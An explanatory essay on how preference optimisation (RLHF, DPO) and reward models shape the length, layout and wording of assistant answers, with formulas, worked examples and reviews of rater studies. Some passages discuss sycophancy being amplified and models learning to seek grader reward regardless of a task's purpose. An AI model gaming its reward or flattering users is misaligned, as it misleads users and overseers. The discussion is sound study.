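# How preference optimisation and reward models shape the form of language-model text

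## How preference optimisation works and what counts as form

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies use it, along with other kinds of training, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They adopted it to make answers more useful and less harmful. Assistants also tend to write in a recognisable way, and researchers suspect that preference optimisation contributes to this.

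### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given.

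The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what look like scraps of web pages, including dated events, a search line and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, produced two tidy sentences, one naming Bush and one giving the dates of his two terms. Both models named the right president. The differences between their responses come from post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

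Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers. For the question about 2006, someone writes a good answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Imitation already determines much of the form, since the model picks up the length and manner of the examples along with their substance.

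Developers then collect preference pairs by drawing two or more answers from the model and asking a rater which is better. Suppose a rater sees the name "George W. Bush" beside the two-sentence answer and picks the longer one. The resulting pair shows which answer was chosen and which was rejected, but not why. The rater may have wanted the dates or a full sentence, or may have found the name alone curt.

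Preference data leaves out other information too. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that raters only have to prefer the chosen answer to the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. Some early raters at Anthropic marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced these ratings to better or worse before training. Lambert also reproduces an example in which ChatGPT offered him two answers with very similar content. A choice between such answers can reflect little except a judgement of form, or chance. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

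A person or an AI judge (a language model that compares answers) can choose the better answer in each pair. In mathematics, a developer can instead pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Outsiders can seldom check what mix of these sources a company uses. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

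### From pairs to a changed model

Two answers and a verdict do not yet tell a model how to write. Most methods bridge the gap with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a numerical score and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater will prefer one to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g), \qquad g = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

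Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. The score of an answer $y$ is $r(x,y)$, and $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, where $\exp(z)$ means $e^z$, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

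Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for an answer in place of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

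The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\phi$ for the scores it gives with them. $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winner), $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the collection, and $\log$ the natural logarithm. If the two-sentence answer about Bush scores one point above the bare name, the pair's loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers for each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs, and averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. Their reward models correctly predicted the choices of the raters who supplied the training data about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which those raters agreed with each other.

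Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to raise the reward model's score. The model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

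$\theta$ stands for the assistant's parameters, $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The dot in $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for any answer, so the average is over the assistant's own answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that this stage of training starts from, usually the SFT model.

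The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the reward for answers that have become more probable than they were at the start of training, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$, so an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.05 points of reward. They added the penalty because a reward model only estimates what raters want, and a model trained too hard to maximise its score will learn to exploit its errors. For most of their models, they also included some ordinary text prediction in the training to keep performance from falling on standard language tests.

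Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. It relies on a solution of the RLHF objective that allows one to read a score off the assistant's own probabilities. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{C}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

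The symbols mean the same as before. The formula has the same form as the reward-model loss, except that $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio replaces the score. Training on the Bush pair makes the two-sentence answer more probable, relative to the reference model, than the bare name.

None of these formulas separates form from content. If raters choose the two-sentence answer, the reward model's scores go up for answers of that kind, whether the raters found it more informative or more courteous. The RLHF Book stresses that SFT adjusts one token at a time towards a fixed example, while preference methods work on whole answers and include examples of what to avoid. Preference methods can therefore easily change traits that no single token carries, such as overall length or tone.

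A newer stage usually follows, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines the reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, but it would also work for the question about 2006. A program could search the answer for "George W. Bush" and give one point if it finds the name and none otherwise. The bare name, the two tidy sentences and the base model's ramble would all pass. The check puts no direct pressure on wording, but wording can still change during training, for instance because a model gets more answers right when it writes out its reasoning at length.

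### What developers set out to change

Developers have published a fair amount about their aims, and form has a modest place in the early statements. Ouyang and colleagues adopted Askell and colleagues' goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. It should help the user with the task, not fabricate or mislead, and not harm people or the environment. These goals can conflict. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases.

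The published instructions, which date from those final evaluations, cover form under helpfulness. Raters were to favour clear language and mark down answers that ramble, run too long or repeat the question. OpenAI's rule of thumb for borderline cases was to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". The explicit guidance on form therefore favoured brevity, while the rule of thumb let raters go by their overall impression. If training on such judgements makes answers longer, the written instructions are unlikely to be the cause.

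Later documents cover form in much more detail. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has whole sections on style (OpenAI, 2025). It tells the model to write succinctly, to use bold type and bullet points judiciously, and to avoid purple prose, hyperbole and cliché. Answers should by default use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and tables. The Spec lists thoroughness and ready-to-use results as reasons for longer answers, and readers' time and developers' money as reasons for shorter ones. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, so some of the form of their output is deliberate. However, the Spec does not specify how each rule is taught, and a company can teach a layout rule as easily through SFT examples as through preference pairs.

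On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that most of the detailed style guidance is being removed and that style will instead adapt to what people prefer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, and adds that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. With fewer written style rules, the form of the models' text presumably depends more on how OpenAI finds out what people prefer, and on whether the judgements it collects match what readers want.

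### Four levels of form

Surface form is how an answer puts its content: its length, layout, words, punctuation and sentence construction. Content is what the answer asserts, recommends or leaves out. Form can vary at four levels, which are easiest to see when a single answer changes at one level at a time. Take this plain version:

> The president in 2006 was George W. Bush. He served two terms, from 2001 to 2009.

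Length can change with no new information. This version takes 36 words over what the first put in 16:

George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006. He served two terms, from 2001 to 2009.

Layout is the arrangement on the page, including headings, lists and bold type:

> **President in 2006:** George W. Bush
>
> - **Terms served:** two
> - **Years in office:** 2001 to 2009

Vocabulary is the choice of words where several would do:

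> The chief executive in 2006 was George W. Bush. His tenure encompassed two terms, spanning 2001 to 2009.

Clause construction is the way the sentences are put together, along with the punctuation that joins their parts:

> The president in 2006 was George W. Bush, who served not one term but two, from 2001 to 2009.

The last version contains a contrast construction, a phrase that rejects one alternative to assert another. Anyone who knows that Bush served two terms already knows that he did not serve just one, so the phrase adds only emphasis.

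Each rewritten answer and its original are nearly a minimal pair, two versions of a text that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Other features still change a little, since the list drops verbs as well as adding bullets, and a change of vocabulary often alters the length slightly. Length is the hardest of the four levels to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. The two sentences about Bush that the rater preferred to his name alone also added two facts, the number of his terms and their dates, so we can't tell from word count alone whether the rater preferred the extra length or the extra facts.

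### Where wording becomes a claim

Some changes in wording also change what an answer asserts. In "I believe the president in 2006 was George W. Bush", the words "I believe" affect more than tone, because they indicate how far the reader can rely on the rest. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI recommends "I believe" for cases where the model has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. By that standard the sentence is misleading, because there is no real doubt that Bush was president in 2006.

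The same document ranks possible answers from best to worst: right and confident, right but hedged, no answer, wrong but hedged, wrong and confident. A hedge therefore lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one, so hedging counts as more than style in this ranking. But in its guidance on length, OpenAI also lists excessive hedging as a fault, alongside disclaimers and repeated apologies, because it wastes time and can sound condescending. Its example is "there is no one-size-fits-all solution".

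Both treatments are reasonable because they concern different hedges. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. Someone writing a quiz might look up the president after reading "I believe" but would have no reason to after reading the plain version, so that hedge is content. The remark about one-size-fits-all solutions can usually be cut without changing what the reader believes or does, and in those cases it is form. A study that counts hedging words will count both kinds together unless someone reads the sentences.

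The 2026 revision started a similar dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the passages OpenAI cut or played down as style guidance included instructions to love humanity and to be curious. He denies that these are mere stylistic preferences. His case is stronger for love of humanity than for curiosity. Love of humanity, if it means anything in a language model, ought to affect what the model recommends. Curiosity is harder to classify, because one answer that the 2025 Spec marked as violating that principle was a correct explanation of encryption, which OpenAI faulted for its dry tone.

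### Cause and extent

The idea that preference optimisation shapes the form of a model's writing contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that preference optimisation caused a given feature. An assistant may favour bulleted lists because raters rewarded them, but it may equally have learned them from web text, the example answers in SFT, RLVR or a written rule about Markdown. Researchers can't identify the cause from the finished assistant alone. They need to compare the same model before and after a given stage, or compare two training runs that differ only in the preferences they use.

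The second claim is that preference optimisation changes only form. Its best-known version is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from text prediction, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The RLHF Book describes the preference stage as largely about style, but it rejects the hypothesis for post-training as a whole, mainly because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can improve a base model's reasoning.

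The answers to the two questions are independent. Preference optimisation could be responsible for every quirk of an assistant's prose and also alter its facts and advice. Or the prose could come almost entirely from SFT, with the preference stage changing little besides which requests the model refuses. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the base model. This is a large change in content, but InstructGPT was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

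## Why a small preference can become a strong habit

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows how a feature that raters only slightly prefer could appear in more than half of a model's answers.

### The solution of the objective

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that training can give every possible answer any probability. The aim is then to find the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximises

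$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

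Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this by rewriting the objective. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and putting that into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ scores higher than any other distribution. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so the factor in their formulas is $\exp(\beta r)$.) DPO uses the same expression for the reward. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between their scores.

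Now consider a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that have it, and $p^*$ the share at the optimum. Adding up the probabilities of the answers with the feature, and of those without, gives

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over reference answers with the feature and $m_0$ the average over those without. If the feature adds $\delta$ to the score of any answer and has no other connection with the score, then $m_1=\exp(\delta/\beta)\,m_0$. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the feature's odds by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

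### A worked example

Suppose that raters choosing between otherwise equally good answers pick the one with the feature 52.4% of the time, a figure from an experiment on raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the feature then adds $\delta=\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096, to an answer's reward.

With β at 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of $\exp(0.96)$, about 2.6. With β at 0.02, the value used in the InstructGPT project, the factor is $\exp(4.8)$, about 122. The table gives the share of answers with the feature at the optimum.

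| Share in the reference model's answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 93% |

The raters' preference is equally weak in every cell, but the size of the penalty relative to the reward for the feature changes. At β = 0.02, raising the feature's frequency from 1% to 55% adds about 0.052 points to the average reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.037 points, so the increase is a net gain. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same increase would be about 0.19 points, and the optimal frequency is only 2.6%.

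The example assumes that the reward model has learned the preference exactly. Because the formula divides δ by a small number, modest errors in δ can change the result greatly. With β at 0.02 and a starting share of 1%, the feature ends up in 10% of answers if the reward model scores it at half its true value, and in 99% if the reward model scores it at double. The example also assumes that the feature is independent of everything else that affects the score and that training reaches the optimum, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

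### One score for the whole answer

Independence fails most obviously when a feature tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. Suppose raters don't care how an answer about President Bush is laid out but want it to include the dates of his terms, which add 0.2 to its score. The reference model uses a list in 10% of its answers, and 60% of the answers with a list include dates, compared with 30% of the others. At β = 0.1, the share of answers with a list rises from 10% to about 15.5%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in a feature's share equals its covariance with $\exp(r/\beta)$ among the reference model's answers, divided by $Z(x)$. Features that tend to appear in high-scoring answers therefore become more common.

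This kind of growth has a limit. In the example, lists cannot exceed 18% of answers, however small β is, because they make up 18% of the answers with dates.

The ceiling no longer applies if the reward model credits the list itself. The model is trained on judgements of whole answers, and the chosen answers have lists more often than the rejected ones. A list is also much easier to detect than a correct date. A reward model that gave some of the credit to bullets would still rank most pairs correctly, and the mistake would show up in its loss only on pairs such as a list without dates against a paragraph with them. If such pairs are rare, the mistake can survive training. The assistant can then earn reward for bullets alone, and the full factor $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ applies to lists even though nobody preferred them for their own sake.

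Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty assigning credit to parts of an answer. The algorithm receives one number for an answer of perhaps several hundred tokens and adjusts the probabilities of all of them. A phrase unrelated to the score appears in both good and bad answers, so its adjustments roughly cancel over many samples, but a phrase that usually accompanies good answers becomes more probable.

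### A cost that no single pair shows

Some faults in a model's writing only appear across many answers. A reader may enjoy "not one term but two" once and be tired of it by the fiftieth answer. But a rater compares two answers to one prompt, and so judges only how the phrase reads there.

The reward is also calculated from one prompt and one answer at a time, so a phrase adds as much on its thousandth appearance as on its first. If it adds δ to each answer that contains it, its contribution to the average reward is δ times the share of answers that contain it, which is highest when every answer does. If readers like a phrase less the more often they see it, the best share for them may be 5% or 10%, but pairwise verdicts are not enough to determine it. The KL penalty does limit the phrase, but only because the reference model used it less often, which may have nothing to do with how soon readers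 tire of it.

Raters can still mark down repetition within a single answer. People who rate hundreds of answers may also tire of a phrase and start rejecting it. If a company collects fresh comparisons from each new model, its data would then partly reflect how tiresome the phrase becomes across many answers. The size of this effect would depend on how many answers each rater reads and how similar they are.

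### How length gets into DPO

Length can enter DPO through its arithmetic. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A longer answer has more terms in its sum. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by the same amount $a$, relative to the reference model. The gap between the two scores is then $\beta a(n_w-n_l)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

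If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 120, $a=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gap is 0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a 60% chance that a rater prefers the longer answer. The loss has gone down, even though the model has learned nothing about what made the chosen answer better. The same change would increase the loss on a pair where the chosen answer is shorter, so the overall effect depends on whether chosen answers tend to be longer or shorter than rejected ones. If raters usually chose the longer answer, making the tokens of long answers slightly more probable is an easy way to fit their choices.

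With unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and RLHF would have the same optimum, and this shortcut would not matter. Real preference data are finite, and researchers have proposed versions of DPO that correct for length.

### When a preference fails to spread

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief. Sycophancy concerns content, but their condition for amplification applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. A feature becomes more common if and only if $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When the optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, this condition holds if reference answers with the feature have a higher average score than those without it.

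A feature can win more than half of its comparisons and still lower the average score. The difference in average score depends on the average log-odds of winning, taken over pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 95% of the answers with a certain turn of phrase beat plain answers 55.1% of the time. In the other 5% the phrase is badly out of place, perhaps a flourish in a message of condolence, and those answers win only 1.5% of the time. The overall win rate is 52.4%, the same as in the worked example, but answers with the phrase now score about 0.015 points lower on average than plain ones, so weak optimisation makes the phrase rarer.

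This exception holds only when optimisation is extremely weak, so it offers limited reassurance. With β at 0.1 and a starting share of 1%, the phrase rises to about 7% of answers, well above the 2.6% in the worked example. The optimum nearly eliminates the out-of-place uses and multiplies the rest, which raters liked just over 52.4% of the time.

A mild preference for a feature is less likely to make it common when the very best answers lack it. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, and a simple example shows the same effect. Suppose the feature always adds 0.096 points, but one plain answer in a hundred is outstanding and scores a full point, and none of the outstanding answers has the feature. At β = 1, the feature still becomes slightly more common, rising from 1% to 1.1% of answers. At β = 0.1, it drops to about 0.01%, because the outstanding answers make up nearly all the output.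 The average preference for a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether it will spread when optimisation is strong. Even a feature that raters mildly dislike could spread if it is common in the best answers.

A reward model's scores can also misrepresent raters' preferences when those preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. In one constructed example with four answers, raters on the whole prefer b to d, d to c and c to b, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Raters favour the answers that agree with the user by an average log-odds of 0.316, but the best-fitting reward model scores those answers 0.066 lower on average than the others.

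The same paper tests the theory on open reward models that other researchers had trained on human comparisons. Its prompts add a user's mistaken belief to a factual question. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the mistake on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and favoured correction on most of them.

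They then drew several answers to each prompt from an SFT model and kept the one that scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N. A larger N strengthens the optimisation without further training because the choice is more selective. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often where the scores favoured agreement and less often elsewhere. This supports the claim that the reward gap predicts the direction of change.

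It is less clear whether the reward models favoured agreement itself. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Their experiment therefore has the same problem as the reward model in the example about lists.

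### Traits that pay everywhere

The formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately. A real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so something it learns on one can carry over to others. Training therefore favours traits that earn reward in many settings.

Researchers have studied this mainly in connection with reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces that, regardless of the task's purpose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and that its final frequency also depends on how likely it was beforehand. The selection effect corresponds closely to the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the prior likelihood to the reference probability.

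In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, a question that people have mostly argued about in words. They report that it held up empirically across different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. One commenter on the post adds that this requires learning in one environment to transfer to the others.

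The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the hypothesis that attending to the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward. In its experiments on four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, the later checkpoints more often followed what they had been led to believe their grader preferred. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training run, though one course project on a different model does not overturn the original result.

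These works mainly concern training against task graders, and none deals with prose style, but the idea that diverse training favours widely useful traits seems to fit form fairly well. A bold heading or a closing summary can go into almost any answer, while knowing when Bush left office helps with very few prompts. If raters slightly reward such a habit on most prompts, and learning transfers between them, training on each prompt will strengthen the habit on the others.

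### How far real training goes

The theory takes δ as given and does not explain why raters would favour long answers over short ones, or lists over paragraphs. If they preferred brevity 52.4% of the time, the same factor of 122 would favour short answers. Only experiments on raters and reward models can show the sign and size of δ for a particular feature.

The theory also does not establish how close real training comes to the optimum, and there is good reason to think that it often stops well short. At β = 0.02, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds by $\exp(50)$, about $5\times10^{21}$. A model at that optimum would give little except the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, unless those answers were extremely improbable under the reference model. Developers have limited computation and can stop training early, and a calculation from β alone ignores both factors.

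Shapira and colleagues likewise assume a reward model with unlimited data and an exact optimum, and they warn that the errors of real reward models could change the predicted effects. The 55% in the worked example is where training would end under these ideal conditions. In practice, a model trained at β = 0.02 might use the feature in 5% of its answers, or in 90% if the reward model overrates it.

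## What human raters and AI judges reward

A preference for one form of answer over another is usually too slight to detect in a single choice, so researchers estimate it from thousands of choices. Some recruit raters for experiments, and others analyse public votes on chatbot answers.

### A slight preference for certain words

The 52.4% in the worked example comes from *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a study of why assistants overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward first looked for words that become more common after post-training. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before assistants were in wide use, and cut each one in half. They then had two Meta models continue the first halves, Llama 3.2 3B Base and the assistant built on it, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

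Each model produced more than two million words. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's, "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

The percentages are imprecise because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two occurrences in a text of this size. A handful more in Base's output would have cut the increase several-fold. The list also includes "radar", which Instruct picked up from a few abstracts about radar.

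Juzek and Ward turned the list into a score. Each word counts for its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and a text's score is the sum over its words. They had Instruct write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They threw out abstracts with fewer than 90 or more than 110 words, and those containing any of 21 notorious words such as "delve", because readers had begun to react against those words. For each set of keywords they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. In these pairs, the high-scoring abstracts had an average score of 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with average lengths of 105 and 104 words.

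The 400 raters came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. They saw the two versions side by side and picked the one they preferred overall. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the word-rich version.

The exclusions removed 46.8% of the participants. Of these 187 people, 158 had failed attention checks, 18 had answered too fast and 11 had completed too few items. None of these rules depends on which version a person chose, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created the preference. But they probably enlarged it, because people who click without reading choose each version about half the time. If everyone excluded had clicked at random, the share for the whole group would have been about 51.3%. A company that screens its raters less strictly might get data closer to that figure. With β at 0.02,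 a preference of 51.3% would take a feature from 1% of answers to about 12% at the optimum, compared with 55% for a preference of 52.4%.

It is also uncertain whether the raters had any preference at all. The study's main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, even though each person supplied about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2, but that value seems to compare the estimate with zero rather than with 0.5, which would be an even split. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

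These raters may have disliked "nuanced", the word whose use grew most between Base and Instruct. They chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and they suggest that the word may have stood out. "Nuanced" also has the highest weight in the score. A single use adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a word-rich abstract. Its growth probably needs some explanation other than a taste like these raters'.

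Other training steps could also have caused Instruct to overuse certain words, since Meta gave it supervised fine-tuning, safety training and practice with software tools as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown these other steps to cause overuse. That is true, but supervised fine-tuning could still be a cause because it would pass on the vocabulary of its examples. Instruct also wrote both abstracts in every pair, and the researchers selected them instead of editing one into the other. The abstracts with more of the overused words could therefore differ in other ways, for instance by containing more contrast constructions, which raters may like for their own sake. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they do not rule it out.

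The experiment is best read as weak evidence that raters like a certain mixture of words. It provides little evidence about any single word, and even less about why raters have this preference. The preference could be generational, since the raters companies hire tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before assistants arrived. Alternatively, people who skim unfamiliar text may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality.

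### What preference data teaches by accident

A developer who collects preference pairs usually has particular values in mind. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of what a reward model learns from the pairs matches those values and how much is a side effect. They call the intended qualities target features and the accidental ones spoiler features.

Their material was a set of 160,800 pairs that Anthropic released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had published two reward models that suited the purpose. It had trained one on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's pairs. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, label every answer for 19 features, of which helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets. They then fitted this equation to each reward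 model's scores:

$$r(x,y)=a_x+\sum_k b_k f_k(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 if the answer has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features leave unexplained. The term $a_x$ absorbs whatever the two answers to a prompt have in common. The coefficient $b_k$, which they call the feature's imprint, is the number of points that go with the feature when the other labels are equal. (Tone is an exception to the 0 and 1, since the labels for it are negative, neutral and positive.)

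| Feature of the answer | Imprint before Anthropic's pairs | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive in tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Harmlessness changed the most, as Anthropic would have hoped. Eloquence counted for less than before, but in the second model it still counted three-quarters as much as helpfulness. The pairs may have helped preserve this preference, because GPT-4 Turbo labelled 32% of the chosen answers eloquent, compared with 27% of the rejected ones.

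The negative imprint for coherence shows why the table can't be read too literally, since raters surely did not want incoherent answers. The labels overlap heavily because a helpful answer is nearly always coherent, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Length was not among the 19 features, so some of the effect attributed to eloquence may be due to length.

The labels for form are also the least reliable. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models label a sample of the same answers, the smaller models' labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but sometimes showed no correlation with them for eloquence and tone. The 0.81 figure is therefore the reward for answers that GPT-4 Turbo labels eloquent.

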